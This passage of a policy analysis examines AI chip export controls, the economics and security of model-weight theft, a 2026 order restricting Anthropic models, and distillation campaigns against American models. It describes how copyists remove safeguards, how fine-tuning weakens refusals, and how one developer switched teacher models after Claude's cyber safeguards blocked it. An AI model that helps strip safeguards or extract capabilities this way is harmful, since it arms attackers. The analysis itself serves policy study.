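Mass fraud hardly needs more chips than a single attack. A thousand simultaneous attacks would fit under the November threshold, and ten thousand would need about eight times the chips it allows. Attacks on this scale are a realistic concern. RUSI mentions a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw, which they had probably found or exploited with AI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects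 attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems on a large scale by 2028.

But an attacker can save most of this compute by using ordinary software to search for vulnerable machines and a large model only for the difficult cases. The attacker can also use software that exploits a known flaw on thousands of machines without running the model again for each one. The controls would mainly limit attacks in which the model has to work out something new for each target.

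National surveillance takes far more compute. Reading a billion people's messages would need about 39,000 H100s, roughly 50 times as many chips as the threshold allows. China could still do this, since it would use only about 1.4% of the country's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk. Watching 100 million cameras with a large model would take three times China's estimated total. A state could instead use a model a hundredth of the size, which would need about 84,000 H100s, or older systems that only recognise faces, but either way it would learn less from each picture.

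For China, the controls limit how thoroughly the state can use AI for surveillance and what else it can do with the chips. They would probably be a bigger obstacle for a poorer country under a US arms embargo, such as Iran, which has fewer large companies that can rent chips abroad. In the rule itself, BIS makes the broader claim that the rule prevents companies from getting enough compute to train or run advanced models. For running a model, that is true only of uses well above the threshold.

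### The case against relying on chip controls

Most known misuse takes very little compute. One server is enough for fraud, blackmail, fake images and spying on a few targets, and for advice on making a biological weapon if the model is capable enough to give it. The controls do almost nothing to stop these harms directly, so any benefit has to come from delay.

Better training methods shorten that delay. Suppose the controls leave a developer with a quarter of the compute it needs to build a model. If better methods halve the requirement every eight months, as they did on average from 2012 to 2023, the developer can build the model after 16 months. If its compute also doubles every nine months, as the world's supply does, it can do so after about eight and a half months.

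Chinese developers have found some of these improvements themselves. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own way of making many copies of a model work together. He thinks preventing Chinese companies from copying American models would slow their progress but not stop it. 80,000 Hours attributes more of their progress to copying. If Fedasiuk is right, Chinese developers could close more of the remaining gap through their own work, which chip controls can slow only by limiting how many experiments the developers run.

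Supporters of the controls can reply that American developers also keep improving, so a Chinese developer may stay about six months behind indefinitely. Each new capability would then reach the public about six months late, which helps if defenders make useful progress during each delay.

The controls may increase misuse if a shortage of chips leads developers to publish model weights they would otherwise have kept secret. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, including winning users abroad, and nobody has shown how much the shortage contributes to their decision.

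## Stealing model weights when chips are scarce

A company or government that wants a better model than any it can build or download can try to steal one. Export controls give it more reason to steal by limiting the chips it can use to train a leading model, but they also make a stolen model less useful by limiting the chips it can run the model on.

### Who makes each argument

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, makes the first half of the argument that stolen weights can substitute for chips. It calls access to a model's weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND making a similar point. Neither work is mainly about chip controls, but the reasoning extends easily to them. Stealing a model would save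 money for a developer with plenty of chips, but it would give a developer without them a model it could not have trained however much it spent.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS reasoned that hostile countries could not train their own advanced models without thousands of chips, so keeping finished weights from them as well would make such models much harder to get. This reasoning implies that chip controls alone would still allow those countries to get advanced models through the theft of weights.

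The complement argument, that running a stolen model can cost more than the thief saves on training, comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He adds that the saving shrinks because the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Stealing a model that would save $100 million when new would save $25 million if it were stolen one year later. But Ord is describing a future in which training compute levels off. If developers keep spending more on training, stealing each new model would save a thief more.

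Running costs also matter far more to a company that wants millions of users than to a spy agency with a few targets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, combined. Such a gap makes it harder to train bigger models and to serve many users, so both arguments can apply to the same company.

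### When scarcity makes theft more attractive

A simple formula shows how the two effects combine:

gain from theft = (capability of the stolen model − capability of the thief's own best model) × compute for running it

Suppose the stolen model has a capability of 1.0 and the thief starts with a model at 0.9 and 100 units of compute. The table shows what happens as export controls reduce the capability of the thief's own model, the thief's compute, or both. The units are arbitrary.

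| Situation | Own capability | Compute | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| Compute halves | 0.7 | 50 | 15 |
| Compute falls by 80% | 0.7 | 20 | 6 |

With the thief's own capability at 0.7, the gain is the same as before the controls when:

(1.0 − 0.7) × compute = 10, so compute = 33.3

The gap in capability has tripled, so the controls have increased the gain from theft and made it more attractive, unless compute has fallen below about 33 units, a third of what it was. In that case, they have made theft less attractive.

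The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how the November 2026 rule on rented compute might affect the incentive to steal weights. On ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies' compute would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100 equivalents if they lost everything they rent abroad. Theft would then become more attractive only if the capability gap widened by nearly 60%.

New controls could discourage theft for a year or so and then encourage it. A company loses compute as soon as its rental contract ends, but its models fall behind only as its rivals train better ones. In the example, halving compute while the company's own model is still at 0.9 reduces the gain to 5. The gain rises to 15 once its model has slipped to 0.7.

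Open-weight models limit the second effect. A company that can download a model at 0.85 never has to use anything worse, so with 50 units of compute it would gain 7.5 from theft, less than before the controls. BIS used similar logic in 2025 when it decided not to control closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. In British tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That gap is small, but it could grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their model weights.

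A spy agency that needs only one server is not limited by compute. What it gains from theft depends only on the capability gap, so chip scarcity either makes theft more attractive to it or makes no difference.

### What the formula leaves out

A theft can fail, so a thief would multiply the gain by the chance of success and subtract the cost of trying. Suppose export controls raise the gain from 10 to 15. At a 20% chance of success, the average gain rises from 2 to 3, before subtracting the cost. If better security halves the chance to 10%, the average gain falls to 1.5, which more than cancels the extra incentive that the controls created.

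A Chinese company that sells abroad could also face lawsuits, sanctions or a place on the Entity List if it is caught stealing weights. A company already on the list has less to lose, so the controls might encourage theft in this way too. An intelligence agency probably worries less about these penalties.

The formula also assumes that the thief runs the model itself. A criminal group could sell the weights to someone with more chips, and anyone who wanted to damage the developer could publish them. Selling or publishing weights doesn't require the thief to have any compute, so a chip shortage would not discourage these thefts.

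Stealing a model's weights gives a thief more than its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that thieves could remove the model's safeguards, and would be free of the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful. A thief can also use the model without the developer watching, so a spy who already has an account with a hosted model might still want a stolen copy.

### What protects the weights

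RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, is the origin of the security levels that developers and researchers now use. Each level corresponds to one of the attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, described earlier:

| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs (OC1) |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) |
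| SL3 | criminal groups and disgruntled employees (OC3) |
| SL4 | most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies (OC4) |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) |

RAND says defences at SL1 to SL4 should be likely to work, while those at SL5, the top level, only "could plausibly" do so.

RAND's recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for attacks by employees. Developers may not yet fully follow the first recommendation. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers' own laptops still hold weights, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

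A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3, at 1,561 gigabytes, takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 145 days at one megabit per second. The slower speed gives the developer far longer to notice the theft. Such limits are practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

Anthropic uses limits of this kind. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the company's earlier commitment to tighten security before training ASL-3 models, its term for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. The tighter security was meant to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and states unable to do so "without significant expense". In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put these protections in place for Claude Opus 4, but it did not claim that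 they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

Bengio and colleagues report that some other developers have promised to protect weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3, while others have made no public promise. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says AI projects "fall far short of state-proof security". In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still described protection against top-tier attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first version of the requirements for the highest level.

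Security may not offset any extra incentive to steal model weights that chip controls create. The controls are aimed mainly at China, and a Chinese intelligence agency would be in one of the two highest attacker classes, while most public security promises concern weaker attackers.

The promises are also hard to check, because developers don't usually publish detailed results of security tests. RAND later studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, and found that a working system needs verification and enforcement as well as written requirements. Developers' own promises usually lack both verification and enforcement.

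### The export control on weights

For a few months in 2025, the United States seemed likely to make some of these protections a legal condition of sending weights abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That is about 11 times the computation used in the previous section's 50-billion-parameter example, and would take about 78 days on 50,000 H100s running at 30% of their top speed.

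BIS chose training compute as a rough measure of capability. It also wanted to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by using another model to generate their training data. If more than 10% of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the operations used to generate that data also counted. If that model's weights were secret, the operations used to train it counted too.

Exporting these weights to any country would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have approved for the 18 allied countries and refused for all others. However, companies from the United States and those 18 countries could have kept weights abroad without a licence, except in Macau and the embargoed countries, if they met BIS's security conditions. Companies in the middle group of countries could likewise have obtained far more chips if they accepted "concrete, verifiable, and robust" security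 measures in their data centres.

The rule could not have prevented theft directly, because thieves do not apply for export licences. But it gave data centres a strong reason to improve their security, because those that did could store the best models and buy more chips. Among the ways export controls might affect weight theft, this incentive is the most likely to have reduced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security also worried about having copies of the weights in more places, noting that after a single theft it would be difficult to stop the weights from spreading around the world.

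Open-weight models were exempt, as were models made by training an open-weight model further, provided the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was the higher of a fixed amount and 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight one. The fixed amount was 2 × 10^25 operations in the agency's explanation but 2.5 × 10^25 in the control itself. BIS thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and knew of no open model that had reached the threshold.

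The exemption for published weights could have led to the open release of some of the capable models the rule was meant to keep out of the wrong hands. Under a new foreign direct product rule, 4E091 also covered weights that foreign developers trained on American-controlled chips, unless they published the weights. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that this gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to publish their models.

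The rule also did little about insiders. US export law usually treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even if the employee works in California. BIS made an exception for foreign staff of companies from the United States and the 18 allied countries. Without the exception, leading developers would have needed licences for many of their own researchers.

BIS never enforced these controls. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. Companies would have had until January 2026 to meet the security conditions for storing weights. Holland & Knight report that BIS formally removed 4E091 in November 2026, along with the foreign direct product rule for weights and the special authorisation for secure data centres. Researchers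 therefore cannot compare thefts before and after BIS removed the control on weights.

### Eighteen days of controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government briefly restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

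The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted that restriction for Mythos 5 and allowed a list of approved organisations to use the model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Cyber Security News reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that he withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June. Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

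Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order surprised lawyers. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, not online access. The June order appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

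An order of this kind could make theft more attractive. A foreign government that can use a model through an ordinary account gains less by stealing it. If Washington cuts off the account, the capability gap widens at once while the foreign government keeps all its chips, so the gain from theft can only rise in the formula. Eighteen days was too short for anyone to plan a major theft in response, but the order may have changed expectations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that leading models are becoming part of national cyber defence and that other countries now know they can lose access within days. They recommend lawful precautions, such as negotiating guaranteed access and keeping open-weight models in reserve, but a less scrupulous government could decide to steal a model instead.

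### What thieves are known to have taken

An insider committed the best-known theft from an AI developer. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While still employed at Google, he founded an AI company in China, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology.

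Ding's case only weakly supports the idea that chip scarcity causes theft. The files he took would help someone who needed more computing power, which is consistent with that idea. But he began copying them in May 2022, five months before the first controls on AI chips, and building his business was another possible motive. He also took designs and software rather than model weights, so his buyers would still have needed factories or chips to use what he took.

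Other known cases involve similar secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company did not think a foreign government was involved. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Both companies are American and have ample access to chips, so scarcity can't explain the alleged theft.

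These cases may reflect what is easy to steal more than what thieves want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer's methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company cannot lock them away in one place as it can with weights. They count 44 ways of attacking these methods, compared with RAND's 38 for weights.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The two leaks that RAND mentions, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, don't contradict this if theft means a break-in. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and one of them apparently passed them on. Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers. Both models' weights ended up on the internet, and whoever leaked them needed no chips to do that damage.

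The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. A state that stole a leading model would have good reason to use it quietly, and the developer might never notice the theft or might choose not to disclose it. But there are no known cases with which to test either argument, and no public evidence that chip scarcity has led anyone to steal weights or decide against it.

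## Copying models through their outputs

A company that can't get a rival's model weights can still train its own model on the answers the rival's model gives. Such copying is far better documented than weight theft, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which says it was a victim, and from the US government.

### How distillation works

Distillation usually has four steps:

1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks.
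2. It sends them to the teacher model and saves the answers.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance code that fails when someone runs it.
4. It trains the student on the rest. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's choice more likely.

The student is normally a model that has already learned language from trillions of tokens of other text. It may be the copyist's own model or a downloaded open-weight model.

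The reasoning a model writes before it answers is the most useful output for training a copy, because the copy can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for this purpose, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of that reasoning.

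The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and that copyists may also want a model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

Developers also use this method to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Whether copying a rival's model is unauthorised depends on the rival's terms. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies that are more than half owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. A Chinese developer that uses Claude therefore breaks Anthropic's terms even if it never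 trains on the answers. Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, but Anthropic also alleges the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud in most countries.

### What American companies and agencies have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

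Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger numbers. The daily averages below are the totals divided by the number of days, assuming three full months for Alibaba and Moonshot.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
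| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime but gave no counts for them. In June, it had already accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an online report from the Washington think tank SCSP. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two figures could count some exchanges twice.

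Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

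In a memo on 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory issued by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is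 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

Some of the dates in the advisory don't match the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models and have given the wrong end date, but they don't explain the mismatch.

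They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for more than half of June under the government's order, and Kimi K3 came out in July. If the claim is true, Moonshot must have used the data late in training, which is possible because fine-tuning can be quick.

On 12 October Anthropic announced that, with new safeguards in place, distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic's figure includes only the extraction it detects. It also covers only reasoning, so a copyist could still train on Claude's final answers. A company can also buy conversations that resellers have recorded, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated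 distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct collection.

### China's replies, and what outsiders can check

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Financial Express, citing AP, reports that after the September advisory China again called the claims unfounded, said that distillation was common across the industry and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Martindale reports that China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models.

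These replies are general denials that don't address particular accounts or dates. Z.ai, one of the accused companies, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the October announcement. SCSP mentions a denial from Alibaba, but it concerned a separate allegation about chip supply.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, technical records and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. A developer like Anthropic can see who sent requests and what they asked, but usually not whether they trained on the answers. SenseTime may be an exception, since Anthropic says the company used Claude to launch and monitor training runs.

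Outside researchers have none of these records. They can question a published model and look for signs of copying, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude, but the model could also have learned this from web pages that quote Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, according to Fedasiuk. The watermarks would be stronger evidence if independent researchers could test for them.

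The counts are also hard to interpret. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said the company was closing "millions of accounts per week" that were helping distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). In October, Anthropic spoke of banning tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns. The two figures probably measure different things.

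Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for export controls, so it benefits if people believe these claims. SCSP takes the threat seriously but still labels the counts as unverified allegations. Will Cong, an academic in Singapore quoted by Financial Express, calls the idea that copying explains China's progress a "contested claim". But several American developers have reported similar behaviour, and the agencies' list covers models from four of them. Large-scale copying probably took place, though the amounts and the benefit to each Chinese model are much less certain.

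### How much compute a copy needs

The earlier training formula (six operations per active parameter for each token) also gives the cost of imitating a teacher. Suppose that:

- one company trains on 200 million exchanges, slightly more than Anthropic counted for all five companies together
- each exchange contains 5,000 tokens, for a total of one trillion
- the student has 32 billion active parameters and goes through the data once
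- the company uses H100s at 40% of their top 16-bit speed.

This takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion = 1.92 × 10^23 operations, or about seven and a half days on 750 H100s. At Spheron's November prices, adjusted for chip speed, it would cost about $270,000. The November 2026 rule allows 757 H100s without a licence, which is enough for the whole job.

Only the number of exchanges comes from a published count, and the estimated training time changes a lot with the other assumptions. If a company collected 10 billion tokens, which would be consistent with the agencies' "billions", training would take less than two hours. If each exchange were four times as long and the company trained on the data three times, training would take 90 days.

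The teacher model's answers could easily cost more than the training. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million. The agencies say Chinese companies found ways to pay less, but access to the teacher still looks like a bigger obstacle than chips at this stage.

Anthropic argued in February that export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training, because copying "at scale requires access to advanced chips". Collecting the teacher's answers takes hardly any of the copyist's own chips, because the teacher runs in someone else's data centre. The argument is stronger for the other work that goes into a competitive model. The table uses the same student, with chips running at 40% of their top speed for training and 30% for inference. The numbers of tasks and users are illustrative.

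| Stage | Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original student | 30 trillion tokens | 750 for about 225 days |
| Imitating the teacher | 1 trillion tokens | 750 for about 7.5 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 50,000 tasks, 1,000 attempts at each, 20,000 tokens per attempt | 750 for about 11 days |
| Serving customers | 10 million users a day, 100,000 tokens each | about 2,500, all the time |

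Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token than imitation because the student has to generate each attempt before learning from it. Developers also do many trial runs before the final one, so the real totals would be higher. A company could skip the stage of training that takes the most compute by downloading an open-weight model, but its student's starting abilities would then be limited to that model's.

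Chip controls therefore hinder a company that copies a rival's model mainly in training its own initial model, running experiments and serving customers. They do little to stop a company that already has a good model from improving it by training on a rival's outputs.

When Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, it used Anthropic's compute instead of its own. Its main purpose may have been to collect training data, but a company short of chips could do the same to serve more customers. The November rule wouldn't stop this if the model ran in the United States, because the rule doesn't cover American data centres.

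### Do the copies show that chip controls work?

Anthropic sees distillation as a sign that the controls are working. It argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends largely on American models, and that people who credit this progress to Chinese ingenuity wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. In July, Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, which would mean that copying has removed about half of the lead.

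The same estimate can support the opposite conclusion, because a control that should produce a lead of 12 to 18 months but produces only six to nine falls well short of its aim. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told AP that Washington has focused on inputs such as chips and may now also have to treat the outputs of leading models as a form of technology transfer, according to Financial Express.

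Both views can be right, since a shortage of chips may lead a company to copy models, and copying may then make the shortage matter less. The views have different implications for policy only if one effect is much larger than the other. If copying is mainly a response to scarcity, tighter chip controls would increase it unless American developers also protected their models better. If companies copy simply because it's cheap, they would do it with or without export controls.

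Low cost seems to be a large part of the reason. Anthropic attributes by far the most exchanges to Alibaba, which has more money and better access to foreign chips than most Chinese developers. Copying a rival's answers also saves research time, which is useful to any developer. Still, Alibaba has much less compute than the leading American companies, so a shortage of compute may also be part of the reason.

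SCSP's comparison of model scores gives another reason for caution. On an index compiled by Epoch AI, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025, according to SCSP's rough readings from a chart. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so much of the narrowing may have come before them, and the gap widened again while they were under way. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP warns that such scores can't separate China's own progress from gains through distillation.

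A company that relies on copying also needs continued access to the teacher model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios argued in his April memo that foreign developers should have little confidence in models built on "such fragile foundations", because American companies will get better at stopping them. But a student model keeps its capabilities after its developer loses access to the teacher, so better protection would slow the next model without affecting those already released.

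### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic says the safeguards that stop criminals from misusing Claude don't carry over to a copy. This is certainly true of safeguards outside the model, such as software that screens requests and staff who ban accounts, because whoever copies the model this way gets only its answers.

Refusals are different because a student model can learn them by imitation if its training data include them. A developer copying a model's coding skills will mostly ask about code, so it will collect few refusals and can easily discard them. It can also keep any restrictions it wants. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

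The student's safety therefore depends largely on its own developer's safety training, which distillation can also weaken. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful test requests that Llama 2 answered rose from under 1% to about 16%. This supports Anthropic's concern, although the model was small and old by current standards, and a developer can repeat the safety training afterwards.

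Tests of Chinese models don't show how copying affects a model's refusals. Kimi K3 readily helped government testers with cyberattacks, and the US government says Moonshot trained it partly on copied answers. But the cause may instead be that Moonshot put little effort into safety. To isolate the effect of copying, a researcher would have to train the same starting model twice, once on a rival's answers and once on similar material from elsewhere, and compare how often each version refuses.

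Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to better general reasoning, which helps with nearly every task. The September report includes no data on this, so others can't tell how large the effect is.

Some copying is meant to transfer dangerous skills. Anthropic says that shortly before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and had another American developer's best model solve them. Anthropic says Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because that model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to The Tribune, Anthropic cites a US government assessment that GLM-5.3 is the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks. If the account is accurate, this is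 the clearest way distillation could lead to misuse, because anyone can now download GLM-5.3.

### Proposed remedies

The September advisory recommends that American developers watch for unusual patterns of use, share information with each other and subtly change the answers their models give to suspected copyists. Developers can also switch suspects to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

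Such measures can also affect honest customers. Anthropic says its detection system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use, which could still mean up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. A customer who secretly received worse answers might never find out. Anthropic also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer that is losing money or thinks its rivals are less strict may not want to do the same. Zhipu's switch to another American model suggests that companies that copy models will move to whichever ones are least protected.

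In the April memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop good practices with them. He also said the government would look for ways to hold foreign groups that copy models accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare's commentators were "underwhelmed" by these commitments.

Bessent went further on 21 July and threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk supports sanctions for large-scale fraud but opposes a ban on distillation itself. He argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading developers but harm everyone else. He thinks existing law gives the government the powers it needs.

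Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls. Seth reported in July that Congress was preparing bills to further restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking machines. Neither those bills nor the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking tools, would directly stop anyone from collecting a model's answers. If Congress tightens the hardware controls, developers will also have to protect their models' outputs, or Chinese companies can make up part of the lost compute by copying those models.

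## Tracking features inside chips

After an AI chip leaves the exporter, BIS has few reliable ways to locate it. Inspectors can visit a data centre and read serial numbers, but labels can be misleading. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers put labels and serial numbers on dummy servers that stood in for machines they had already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

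Some lawmakers and researchers want chips to report their own location, because a dummy server could not pass a check that requires the real chip. Critics worry that such features would make the chips easier to attack.

### How a location check by signal delay works

Each recent AI chip contains a secret key, a number that should never leave the chip. The chip can use the key to sign a message, and others can check the signature without learning the key. In a process called attestation, the chip uses such signatures to prove its identity and often the state of its firmware, or built-in software.

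A location check combines the signature with a clock. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops timing when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

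The random number changes every time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The conversion is:

greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip needs time to sign the reply. These delays can only make a chip look further away than it is.

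The 1,000 km limit assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a chip with a direct radio link could be up to 1,500 km away and still reply in 10 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would therefore use 1,500 km as the limit.

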